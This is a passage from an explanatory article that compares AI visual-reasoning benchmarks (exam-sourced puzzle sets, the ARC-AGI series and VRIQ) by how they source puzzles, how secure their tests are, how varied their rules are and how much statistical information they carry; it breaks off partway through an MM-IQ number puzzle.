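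These scores are much higher than those on *VisuLogic*, mainly because VisualPuzzles covers more than finding rules. It has five categories, and in one of them, deductive reasoning, the solver draws conclusions from stated premises. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 83.5% of those right. The inductive category, in which the solver has to find the rule, is closest to *VisuLogic*, and so are its scores (in percent):

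| | VisuLogic | VisualPuzzles, inductive | VisualPuzzles, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 27.3 | 41.3 |
| o3 | 29.5 | 27.3 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6 | 29.7 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.5 | 38.8 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek with tools | 49.1 | 47.4 | 75.0 |
| People | 51.4 | 50.0 | 75.0 |

The first two columns never differ by more than 3.3 points. This agreement means little for the weaker models, because guessing gives 25% on both sets. For the stronger systems and for people, it suggests that two teams collecting puzzles separately produced tests of about the same difficulty, though they may have collected some of the same puzzles, since both drew on public sources. From 2025 to 2026, the overall VisualPuzzles score, which is an average, made models look much better at finding rules than they were.

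In *Oedipus and the Sphinx*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) took the 1,613 puzzles in ReasonBench from the civil service exam, Mensa tests and Raven's matrices. The civil service exam accounts for 1,439 of them, or 89%. About a third of all the puzzles are again about quantity.

The best of the 11 models tested, Gemini 2.0, scored 27%. Random guessing would average about 24%, rather than the 25% expected with four options, because the Mensa and Raven puzzles have six to eight options.

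ReasonBench shows one advantage of exam puzzles: large numbers of people have already tried them. For the civil service items, Zhang, Ji and colleagues took human accuracy from FenBi, an online platform where candidates practise, so they didn't have to recruit anyone. Only three volunteers took the Mensa and Raven items. The human average for the whole set was roughly 69%.

The VisReason benchmark, from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, moves further from the exam format. Its 1,505 questions come from websites and a repository of Chinese civil service exams, but graduate students rewrote them, and only 40.9% are multiple-choice. In the others, the model fills in a blank, writes a longer answer or draws a box around part of the picture. Each question had its answer type chosen by at least three annotators and then went through two more checks, which removed unclear ones. Collected puzzles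 therefore don't have to be multiple-choice, although another AI model, GPT-5-mini, has to mark the longer answers.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the models, 47.5%, while people scored 71.4%. On inductive reasoning, it scored 53.1% and people scored 80.6%. The testers ran Gemini at low reasoning effort to save money, which probably made the gap look larger than it was. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1% at low effort and 33.2% at high effort. The ten categories also include Sudoku, working out where a photo was taken and spotting differences between pictures, so the overall score is a poor measure of abstract reasoning.

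### Puzzles from primary school exams

Huti and colleagues built their Visual Reasoning Benchmark from exams for children. Its 701 questions come from a non-verbal reasoning paper that Zambian pupils take at the end of primary school and an entrance exam for a network of Indian boarding schools. The tasks include analogies, odd-one-out puzzles, sequences, grids and matching.

Three people answered each question independently. The team dropped 34 questions because no answer had a majority and 10 because of faulty images or presentation. All three people agreed on 658 of the remaining questions, and two agreed on the other 43.

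The benchmark separates models well. Huti and colleagues tested 45 models, whose scores ranged from 23%, which is no better than guessing, to 78% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 76%, and Kimi-K2.5, the best model with publicly available weights, scored 60%.

Of the visual skills, folding lowered accuracy the most, by an estimated 9 points or so after controlling for the model, the exam and the type of task. Reflection lowered it by 5.8 points and rotation by about 5, while changes in size raised it by about 5. These effects can be estimated because the scores are well above chance, unlike those in the 2025 *MM-IQ* results.

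For classroom use, Huti and colleagues set a minimum score of 94%, the share of questions on which all three markers agreed. This threshold is rather arbitrary because it measures agreement between adults, two of whom were education experts, and the pupils who sit these exams probably score lower.

### Copyright and test security

Someone usually owns the rights to exam puzzles. Cai and colleagues describe their questions as publicly available, and Xu and colleagues write that they followed the relevant licences and regulations. But people don't necessarily have the right to republish a question just because they can read it online. A team that writes its own generator largely avoids this problem.

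Publishing puzzles can also harm the original test. Zhang, Ji and colleagues made all their data public, including 74 Mensa items and 100 Raven items. Psychologists still use Raven's matrices to assess people, and someone who has seen an item and its answer may get an inflated score. Publishing old civil service questions is less of a concern, because candidates already practise on them.

Huti and colleagues keep their images and answers private, though they publish their prompts and code and work directly with developers who want to test a model. Keeping the images and answers private makes it harder for the answers to end up in training data, but outside researchers can't easily check the answer key. The protection is also incomplete, because thousands of pupils have already seen the original papers and copies may be online.

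If a collection leaks, replacing it is slow. Four years of the Zambian exam paper and nine years of the Indian exam provided only 745 questions, including faulty ones that the team later removed.

### Translation and scan quality

Translation is a fairly small problem for puzzles made only of shapes. Some of the English in MM-IQ is awkward, such as the instruction to choose an option "to present a certain regularity", but the picture makes the task clear. Translation matters more in VisualPuzzles, where 43% of the questions have answer options in words and a mistranslated premise could change the answer. Song and colleagues sensibly translated by hand and used mostly basic vocabulary.

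Poor scans may be a bigger problem. Huti and colleagues left faded lines and photocopying marks in their images because teachers and pupils would upload pictures like that. They rated each image for quality, and average accuracy fell from 38% on clean images to about 30% on those with moderate flaws.

The best models lost the most accuracy on the poorly scanned questions. Huti and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely on matching exact pixels. A simpler explanation is that a model already guessing at 25% can't do much worse when the image degrades, whereas a model scoring 75% can. The poorly scanned questions may also be harder. Adding the same marks to clean images and retesting the models would show whether the marks themselves lower accuracy.

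A benchmark meant to predict how well a model will work in a classroom should measure how well the model handles flawed images. But in a benchmark that is supposed to measure reasoning, an eight-point effect of image quality is a serious problem, which a generator avoids by drawing every puzzle cleanly.

### Difficulty set for trained candidates

An exam can separate human candidates well and still be a poor test for models. Its writers choose questions that some candidates will get right and others wrong. If every model is far weaker than those candidates, all the models score near chance and the exam can't separate them. This happened with *MM-IQ* and *VisuLogic* in 2025. The primary school questions in the Visual Reasoning Benchmark could already separate models when the adult exams were only starting to do so. Qwen3-VL, for example, scored about 45% on the Visual Reasoning Benchmark,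 while its largest version scored 34.4% on *VisuLogic* with extended reasoning.

The difficulty of *VisuLogic* has become an advantage now that scores on it range from the thirties to the sixties. Developers had already adopted it before scores reached that range. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes *VisuLogic* and VisualPuzzles among its standard tests, which makes it easier to compare models from different companies.

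The candidates' training is harder to deal with. People who prepare for the civil service exam learn which features its writers like to use, such as the number of points where lines cross, which someone new to the exam may never think to count. This could explain why the human average was roughly 69% on ReasonBench, where it comes mostly from people practising for the exam, but only about 51% on MM-IQ and VisuLogic. The puzzles and testing conditions also differed, so practice may account for only part of the gap. To the extent that it does, these puzzles measure familiarity with the exam as well as the ability to find a new rule.

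## The case for newly written puzzles and mixed designs

Developers can prepare for generated puzzles by studying the generator, and for exam puzzles by buying practice books. Some researchers therefore want people to write new puzzles for each benchmark and keep some of them secret.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued for newly written puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objects to generating puzzles from a fixed "master" program because somebody had to write that program, so it is probably fairly simple, and a developer who works out how it makes puzzles could solve all of them. RAVEN's solver, which gets every matrix right once it has the rules and values, supports his point. The problem with IQ tests is that developers can look up the questions, solve them and build the solutions into their system.

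Chollet's alternative was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 tasks. According to *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he designed them by hand. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) and has two successors.

### How an ARC task works

The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Here is a toy task from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*. Each number is a colour, 0 is the background, and a slash separates the two rows of a grid.

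| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Second example | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Third example | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the one colour that appears in it, so the answer is 8 8 / 8 8. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In one task, the solver extends a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. In another, the solver counts the objects and picks the one that appears most often.

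The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, with no answer options to pick from. A single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong, so random guessing would score practically zero.

Chollet also lists the knowledge the tasks assume, which he tried to keep close to what people are born with. Solvers need to recognise objects, even partly hidden ones, and understand movement towards a goal. They also need to count to about ten and know simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation, and the difference between inside and outside. The tasks contain no words or pictures of real things. Chollet concedes that scientists don't know exactly which knowledge is innate, so his list may be wrong in places.

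### Public and hidden tasks

Chollet published 800 of the 1,000 tasks, half for training and half for evaluation, and kept 200 private. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2024, now divides its tasks into three groups:

- Public tasks are free for anyone to use.
- Semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models. These models run on their makers' computers, so the testers have to send the tasks to the company.
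- Private tasks are for ARC Prize's competitions, and only a few trusted parties have access to them.

ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data from the semi-private tests. It accepts that some tasks may leak anyway and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

Hidden tasks can expose a system that does well mainly on tasks its developer could study. In 2024, ARC Prize retested the program that won the first ARC competition in 2020. *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program scored 39% on the public evaluation tasks but only 17% on the semi-private ones. Part of the drop is because the public tasks are easier. The score of Claude 3.5, a general model, also fell, from 21% to 14%. But the 2020 program lost more than half its score and Claude only a third, so the program was probably tuned to the public tasks to some extent.

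Hidden tasks also become less reliable as tests when they are reused. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks and gave entrants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed very little about the tasks, but a team could keep the changes that raised its score and drop the rest, gradually fitting its program to tasks it had never seen.

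A bigger problem was that many of the tasks didn't require much abstraction. The best individual entry in 2020 solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%. Although the tasks were written by hand, most of the successful programs solved them by brute-force search. They tried combinations of simple operations written by the developers, such as rotating or cropping a grid, until one turned every example input into its output.

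### Testing the tasks on people

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's staff and partners wrote more tasks than they needed and discarded many after testing them on people. They kept the same format but made the tasks harder to solve by brute-force search, often by combining several rules. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole with the same shape. In another, the solver has to recolour each shape according to how many holes it has, using a key in the grid that matches colours to numbers.

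The team tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each correct task. The team kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. Reviewers then compared the remaining tasks and removed overlaps, which they defined as pairs that a single program could probably solve.

The final public, semi-private and private evaluation sets have 120 tasks each, and another 1,000 easier or older public tasks are for training. The team distributed the evaluation tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. This fixed a flaw in ARC-AGI-1, where a gap between public and hidden scores could just mean that one set was easier.

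ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the tasks. This means that up to ten people tried each task and at least two of them solved it. Across all the human tests, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted. A model that scored 80% would therefore be well below the advertised 100% but probably above a typical participant.

### From grids to games

Because ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 share a format, developers can generate huge numbers of similar tasks and train a model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. New tasks offer less protection once the format is familiar, so the foundation changed the format for the third version.

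*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. The player can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, a click on any cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trying things, then plan a way to win. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing for the first time.

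ARC Prize set up its own game studio, where developers often worked on three or four games at once. Coming up with an idea for a game was often harder than programming it. Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set.

To check for overlap within the set, the team looked for a single program that solved two games in at most half the combined length of their separate solutions. This test is lenient. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, a joint program can't be shorter than either, so it can reach half their combined length only if the same shortest program solves both games. The test would therefore catch near-copies but miss two games that share, say, 60% of their logic.

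The team also checked that random button presses would beat a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for tutorial levels. Ten people then tested each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level. The foundation tested 414 candidates with 486 people and kept about a third of the games, 25 as public, 55 as semi-private and 55 as private.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how the public and hidden games compare. The paper describes the public games as intentionally easier, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. This matters because ARC Prize compares public and semi-private scores when it verifies outside submissions. Outsiders can't settle the question by looking at the games, and ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the 25 public ones, according to Stanford AIMS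 Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* page.

### Pictures or numbers

People see ARC tasks as coloured grids, but models usually receive them as text. The tasks are stored as lists of numbers, and the colours are only a way of displaying them. ARC Prize doesn't require a model to accept images to be tested.

The difference is enormous. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler tasks in the same format. Each task is built around one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. These are the accuracies in percent, all at medium reasoning effort:

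| Model | Numbers | Image | Image, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People, who saw images, scored 73%. Depending on the format, o3 did slightly better than people or very poorly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. They also had to answer with a grid of numbers, whereas people used an editing tool, so part of the drop may come from converting colours into numbers. Models released since then may do much better with images.

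Images can still help with part of the task. In *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), models found better rules when they saw the examples as images, but they applied rules better in text. Using images to find the rules and text to apply them raised accuracy by an average of 3.2%. This is probably because the overall pattern is easier to notice in an image, while it is easier to get every cell right in text.

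Representing colours as numbers also allows solutions that no person looking at the colours would think of. In one ConceptARC task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted all the examples, but it relied on an arbitrary code and gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

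In ARC-AGI-3, too, the player receives each screen as a grid of integers from 0 to 15, according to ARC Prize's *game schema*, though developers can turn the grid into a picture. ARC Prize reports that the leading entry in its 2026 competition, as of June, switched between an image, the text grid and enlarged sections of the board. But a model can do well on any of the three ARC versions without reading a picture. ARC scores are therefore evidence about finding rules, and only weak evidence about vision. They shouldn't be compared directly with scores on *VisuLogic* or *MM-IQ*, where the model has to work from an image.

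### How VRIQ combines sources

*VRIQ*, by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, does test vision and combines all three sources in one benchmark. It has 1,391 puzzles in five categories, each with an abstract version made of shapes and a natural version made of pictures of real things.

| Category | Abstract | Natural | Source of the abstract puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualization | 210 | 111 | solids built in Tinkercad, a 3D modelling program |
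| Figure rotation | 198 | 97 | Python code |
| Matrix prediction | 141 | 146 | adapted exam problems and the authors' own |
| Odd one out | 106 | 149 | adapted exam problems and the authors' own |
| Sequence completion | 133 | 100 | adapted exam problems and the authors' own |

The team first removed adapted problems that were ambiguous, hard to read or outside the five categories. They then altered the rest slightly and redrew them in a common layout, which also removed most differences in scan quality. Every puzzle, whatever its source, then had to pass the same check by two solvers.

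Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote all the questions for the natural puzzles. They took the pictures from public sources or generated them with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One sequence shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the options are a frog egg, an adult frog, a fish and a lizard. Chollet would presumably reject this puzzle, because a solver who has never learned how frogs develop would have to guess. GPT-5.1 is also one of the models tested, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that its scores on the natural puzzles are not independent of where the pictures came from.

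Mixing sources is practical because each suits a different task. Code can rotate a figure by an exact angle, a modelling program can draw a solid from any side, and exams offer a wide range of rules for matrices. But the source then changes along with the task. Claude Opus 5, for example, got 76.8% of the abstract rotation puzzles right and 23.8% of the 3D ones. Rotation may be easier for it, or it may read flat figures drawn by code more easily than pictures of modelled solids. The scores don't show which, because there are no hand-drawn or exam-sourced rotation puzzles to compare.

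In the other three categories, a researcher could compare adapted exam problems with newly written ones, but would need a label on each puzzle giving its source. The published counts are by category only.

The comparison between abstract and natural puzzles has a similar weakness. The two sets match by category but not puzzle by puzzle, so a natural matrix puzzle may have an easier rule than an abstract one. Isolating the effect of real objects would require two versions of each puzzle with the same rule, one abstract and one natural.

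A cleaner design would include puzzles from every source in every category. With three sources, five categories and 100 puzzles in each of the 15 groups, the benchmark would need 1,500 abstract puzzles, almost twice as many as *VRIQ* has. Even then, each group's score would have a margin of error of up to ten points, so only large differences between sources would show up.

### What hand-written puzzles cost

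Developing games is expensive. On its *ARC-AGI-3* web page, ARC Prize told potential sponsors that every donation above $5,000 would pay for one new game. At that rate the 135 games would cost about $675,000, though a fundraising figure may not match the true cost. Human testing is probably only a small part of this, since the payments come to roughly $400 to $600 per finished game if each of the 486 participants attended one session. Static puzzles are much cheaper to make. The *VRIQ* team was three authors and three paid undergraduates.

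The spending also has to be repeated. Leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% or 99.9% by September, depending on the software used to run it. A generator can produce harder versions of its puzzles at little cost, but a studio has to think of new games.

High costs lead to small test sets. A score near 50% on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 has a margin of error of about nine points, compared with three points on the 1,000 puzzles of *VisuLogic*. For 55 games, the margin would be about 13 points if each game were scored as a pass or a fail. The actual scoring gives partial credit, which probably reduces the margin somewhat.

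Hand-written puzzles also reflect their authors' habits. Chollet designed all of ARC-AGI-1, and competitors could study 800 of his tasks to learn what he liked. He acknowledged in 2019 that many tasks might overlap in concept and that writing tasks by hand could lead to low diversity. This weakens his case against generators, because a single author also has a limited number of ideas, though presumably more than RAVEN's four rules. ARC-AGI-3 had more than a dozen developers, which should add variety, but they all followed the same design rules.

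Chollet objected only to generators that stay the same. For the long term, he suggested a "teacher" program that would keep learning and inventing tasks that were new and challenging for the systems it tested. It would use material from the real world so that it didn't run out of new tasks.

A cheaper option is to use puzzles that people already write for fun. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has 62,231 logic puzzles by 814 creators, taken from a Japanese puzzle community. A solver program confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. The solutions are rarely online because the community considers it rude to post them.

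*Puzzling-Bench* draws on a question-and-answer site where people keep posting new puzzles. It sets aside 254 that were posted after the training data for six of the nine tested models had been collected. This takes almost no work, and anyone can inspect all the puzzles, but each new model has to be tested on a newer batch.

Neither benchmark can replace abstract visual puzzles. Pencil puzzles come with stated rules. Only a third of the puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* have images, and many of those also involve riddles, ciphers or wordplay.

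## Which source gives more varied puzzles

The main argument for exam puzzles is that they are more varied than generated ones. Puzzles can vary in appearance, in format, or in the rule the solver has to find, but only varied rules test whether a model can find new rules. A generator that draws the same size progression with triangles, gears and letters, sometimes as a matrix and sometimes as a sequence, varies the appearance and format but not the rule.

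A set can have many puzzles and rules but only one format. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the *VisualSphinx* training set from 2,400 Chinese civil service exam puzzles. A language model summarised the rule behind each puzzle, then altered and combined the summaries until the team had 40,000 rules it considered usable. Programs drew each rule in three styles. With reshuffled answers and extra distractors, this produced more than 660,000 puzzles, or about 16 per rule. All of them show four images and a question mark.

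### MM-IQ's comparison table

Cai and colleagues support their criticism of generated puzzles with a table of ten benchmarks, including their own. They tick the labels that apply to each one, in three groups:

| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Input shape | geometric, abstract, concrete object |
| Problem configuration | Raven-style matrix, visual analogy, odd one out, extrapolation, arithmetic, grouping |
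| Reasoning paradigm | the eight kinds of reasoning in *MM-IQ* |

The groups correspond roughly to how the puzzles look, what format they take and which rules they use. Part of *MM-IQ*'s lead over the older sets reflects a real difference in variety, since RAVEN has no puzzles that involve rotating solids or finding the odd one out. But the table doesn't reliably show how many rules a solver has to find.

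Each kind of reasoning covers many rules. In one *MM-IQ* puzzle, every figure has seven points where lines cross. In another, the third figure has as many crossings as the first two combined. A benchmark with both rules gets the same tick for mathematics as a benchmark with only one. The ticks also don't show how common each kind is, so *MM-IQ* gets a full tick for each of the two kinds that make up less than 2% of its puzzles apiece. Some features count twice. Real objects appear under both input shape and reasoning paradigm, and arithmetic appears both as a configuration and as part of mathematics.

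The choice of labels also affects the ranking. *MARVEL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmarks on six patterns, and its own benchmark covered all six. Cai and colleagues adapted this list by merging two of the patterns, quantities and mathematics, and adding three new ones. MARVEL then covered five of the eight, although its puzzles hadn't changed. Each paper's table favoured its own benchmark.

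The table also lists the size of each set, but it counts puzzles for RAVEN and rules for SVRT, an older test in which the solver sorts images of irregular shapes into two groups. RAVEN's 14,000 puzzles share four rules. SVRT has 23 rules, and a program can draw any number of images for each.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk, whose survey Cai and colleagues cite, more usefully separate puzzle sets whose rules come from a fixed list, such as RAVEN, from those with a practically unlimited range of rules, such as Bongard problems. The *MM-IQ* table has no row for this distinction.

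### How many rules each set has

Some sets can be compared directly, because their makers list the rules or write a separate task for each one:

| Set | Who makes the puzzles | Puzzles | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | program | 70,000 | 4, applied to 5 attributes |
| PGM | program | 1.42 million per version | 29 triples |
| SVRT | program | unlimited | 23 |
| SPHINX | program | 2,500 | 25 tasks |
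| RuleForge | program | 108,797 | 62 basic rules |
| ARC-AGI-1 | a person | 1,000 | up to 1,000 |

The last column is only a rough comparison, because a RAVEN matrix combines several rules and a SPHINX task can contain more than one. Some ARC tasks probably overlap too, as Chollet acknowledged. Still, ARC has far more rules than the others, though its coloured grids look much alike and share one format.

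VisualSphinx would have the highest count in the table, with 40,000 rules, but that number is less certain. Feng and colleagues mapped rules using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The generated rules covered a wider area than the exam rules, but the map included up to 60,000 generated rules and only 2,400 from exams. The map also reflects how the model worded each rule. Two descriptions could land far apart because one mentions stars and the other arrows, even if both say that the number of shapes increases by one.

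In the exam collection *VisuLogic*, Xu and colleagues classify 35.3% of the puzzles as quantity, 23.1% as spatial, 13.6% as position, 9.0% as style, 8.2% as attributes and 10.8% as other. Their separate training set of 4,296 puzzles has a similar mix, with 30.7% quantity and 25.5% spatial. *MM-IQ* has just as strong an emphasis on counting, so the emphasis probably comes from the exams and not from how any one team chose its puzzles.

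A standard way to measure how evenly puzzles are spread across categories is to square each category's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. *VisuLogic* scores 4.5, so its six categories are about as varied as 4.5 equal ones. SPHINX scores 25 if each of its tasks counts as a category, but 4.9 if each of its five broad families does. Like the ticks in the *MM-IQ* table, this measure depends heavily on how finely the puzzles are divided.

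Exams repeat the same kinds of puzzle, which is why candidates can practise for them. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) takes 1,044 puzzles in six categories from an exercise book with more than 16,000. A book that size is unlikely to have a new rule for every puzzle, and learners use such books to practise the same kinds repeatedly. Benchmark makers sometimes add to the repetition. Jiang and colleagues took most of their 770 puzzles from websites, including ones for civil service candidates, but made 220 themselves by copying the pattern of an existing puzzle and drawing new shapes, which adds no new rules.

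The criticism of generated puzzles is therefore fair for RAVEN and PGM. Exam writers have used solids, symmetry, crossings, overlays and letters, and 2,710 of their puzzles are unlikely to rely on only 20 or 30 rules. It is plausible but unproven that exam puzzles are also more varied than those from a generator that can combine 62 basic rules.

### What repeated rules do to a score

Repetition also makes a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. Suppose a program makes 10,000 puzzles from 25 templates, 400 from each. A model that solves one puzzle from a template will probably solve many of the others, so the 400 results are partly copies of each other. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on the values of language models, credits to Kish:

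design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of puzzles per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on two puzzles from the same template. ρ is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if the model always gets a template's puzzles all right or all wrong. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 399 × 0.2 = 80.8, so the 10,000 puzzles carry as much information as about 10,000 / 80.8 ≈ 124 independent ones. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 8.8 points, compared with 1 point for 10,000 independent puzzles.

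Doubling the set to 20,000 puzzles from the same templates would give only about 124, while spreading the original 10,000 over 50 templates would give 245. Even the wider margin may be too narrow, because *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that such error estimates become unreliable with fewer than about 50 groups.

The correction matters only if the tester wants to draw conclusions beyond the templates. To measure how well a model solves those 25 kinds of puzzle, the tester can count all 10,000 puzzles separately. But for conclusions about abstract visual reasoning in general, the 25 templates are a small sample of all the rules the makers could have used.

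The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out the correction for tests in which several questions share a text. The corrected standard error was three times the simple formula's result on one reading test, but only 1.1 times on another.

The closest measured case to puzzle templates is a set of text questions about machine maintenance. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 questions from 118 rules and estimated a correlation of about 0.9 between questions from the same rule, which would widen the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. That estimate looks too high. It would mean that models got nearly all or almost none of a rule's questions right, but on average only 18.8% of rules fit that pattern. Accuracy varied across rules with a standard deviation of about 22 points, which at an overall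 accuracy of 75% implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 and a margin of about 4 points. So 0.2 is a reasonable guess for puzzles too, though it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

With the same correlation, the 2,500 puzzles in SPHINX give about as much information as 120 independent ones, and the margin of error on GPT-5's 51.1% score grows from 2 points to 9. GPT-5 still trails people by 25 points, which is far too much to be chance, but its four-point lead over GPT-5 Mini might not hold on other tasks.

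Exam puzzles also reuse rules, but probably to a lesser degree. If the 1,000 puzzles in *VisuLogic* used 100 rules ten times each, the design effect would be 2.8 and the set would be equivalent to 357 independent puzzles. That is almost three times the equivalent number for the 10,000 generated puzzles. The figure of 100 rules is only an illustration, because nobody can work out the true figure without a count of the rules.

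### Rules left out of training

Having many rules is useful mainly because a model can do well on familiar rules and badly on new ones. One of the PGM tests left half the range of values out of training, and other researchers have left out whole rules.

Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trained networks on I-RAVEN matrices without progressions and then tested them on progressions. The best network, which received the matrices as text, scored 92.6% on the rules it was trained on and 47.0% on progressions. When Li also removed arithmetic from the training data, it scored 93.4% on the remaining rules and 31.5% on the omitted ones. Guessing would give 12.5%.

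In a milder test, the network knows every rule but has never seen it applied to a certain attribute. The training puzzles in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2024) keep, for example, size constant along each row, and the test puzzles make it change. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, designed a network for such tests, with these results:

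| Attribute that stayed constant in training | Accuracy on new puzzles, % |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary I-RAVEN) | 95.9 |
| Colour | 80.3 |
| Position | 79.3 |
| Size | 73.5 |
| Type | 59.4 |
| Colour and size | 44.7 |
| Colour and type | 34.3 |
| Size and type | 32.1 |

A score of 95.9% on RAVEN-style puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a network can solve puzzles even slightly different from those it was trained on. However, these networks are small and were trained only on matrix puzzles, so a general model may transfer more of what it has learned to new puzzles.

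Alam and colleagues ran a similar experiment with vision-language models, training them on 20 of the 25 SPHINX tasks. They report that this also helped on the other five, but some of those five are closely related to the training tasks. The models trained on arithmetic sequences and were tested on sequences with several columns. They also trained on finding the odd border pattern and were tested on wallpaper patterns. The result shows that training carries over to related tasks, but not that the models can find a wholly new rule.

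*Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) separates these two cases. In its games, the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover which paths the hidden rules allow. The model receives the grid as text, so the games don't test vision. Four of the games used to check progress combine rules from the training games in new ways, and four others use rules absent from training. Training improved Qwen3.8-27B on both kinds, but from a very low level. On 17 private games with new rules, the number of levels it solved rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700.

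Ning and colleagues also told some models the rules. On the first five levels of each game, this raised Claude Opus 5's score from 59.9 to 97.8, where 100 roughly means solving every level as efficiently as people do. General advice of the same length raised it only to 63.6. Finding the rule was therefore most of the difficulty for this model, and a benchmark that keeps reusing rules would leave out the hardest part. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, because it struggled to apply the rules even after being told them.

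Exam puzzles allow only an indirect version of this test. Xu and colleagues trained a model on their 4,296 extra puzzles, and its score on *VisuLogic* rose from 25.5% to 31.1%. If a few rules covered most of the puzzles, this training should have raised the score more. The small gain fits the view that exam puzzles are varied, but the model may instead have failed to perceive the figures clearly. The comparison with RAVEN is also uneven, because RAVEN networks get about ten times as many training puzzles.

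### Counting the rules in exam puzzles

A direct count of different rules would be better evidence. Two people could take 200 random puzzles from each source, solve them separately and write down each rule. The samples have to be the same size, because a larger one will usually contain more rules.

The coders would also have to agree in advance on what makes two rules different. They could follow PGM, which describes a rule by naming a feature and what happens to it. "Crossings stay the same" and "crossings add up" would then be two rules, but a constant five crossings and a constant seven would count as the same rule. Without such a convention, one coder might find 30 rules where another finds 150, and the count would be no better than the labels in the *MM-IQ* table.

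The most useful figure would be the number of rules that occur only once in the sample. If 50 of the 200 puzzles each have a rule that no other puzzle in the sample shares, the Good–Turing estimate is that about a quarter of the puzzles outside the sample need a rule that isn't on the list yet. For RAVEN the figure would be close to zero, because its four rules and five attributes allow at most 20 pairings, and nearly all of them would appear within a few dozen matrices.

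## Whether the marked answer is the only right one

Suppose a puzzle shows one dot, then two, then four, and the solver has to pick the next picture. Eight dots would be right if the number doubles each time, but seven would be right if it grows by one, then two, then three. Both rules are natural. The second also gives the most pieces someone can cut from a pizza with zero, one, two and three straight cuts.

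For any fourth number, some formula gives 1, 2, 4 and then that number, so strictly speaking no puzzle of this kind has only one possible answer. A sound puzzle needs one option that follows from a simple rule, and no other option that follows from a rule about as simple. Whether it has this depends on the options as well as the pictures. If the pictures show 1, 2 and 4 dots and the options are 3, 8, 12 and 20, the answer is 8, because the number of dots doubles each time. Including 7 among the options would make the puzzle faulty, because 7 follows from adding 1, then 2, then 3.

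*MM-IQ* has a number puzzle in which the options give this kind of protection. Each figure has a number in every corner, and one number is missing:

| Figure | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 6 | ? |

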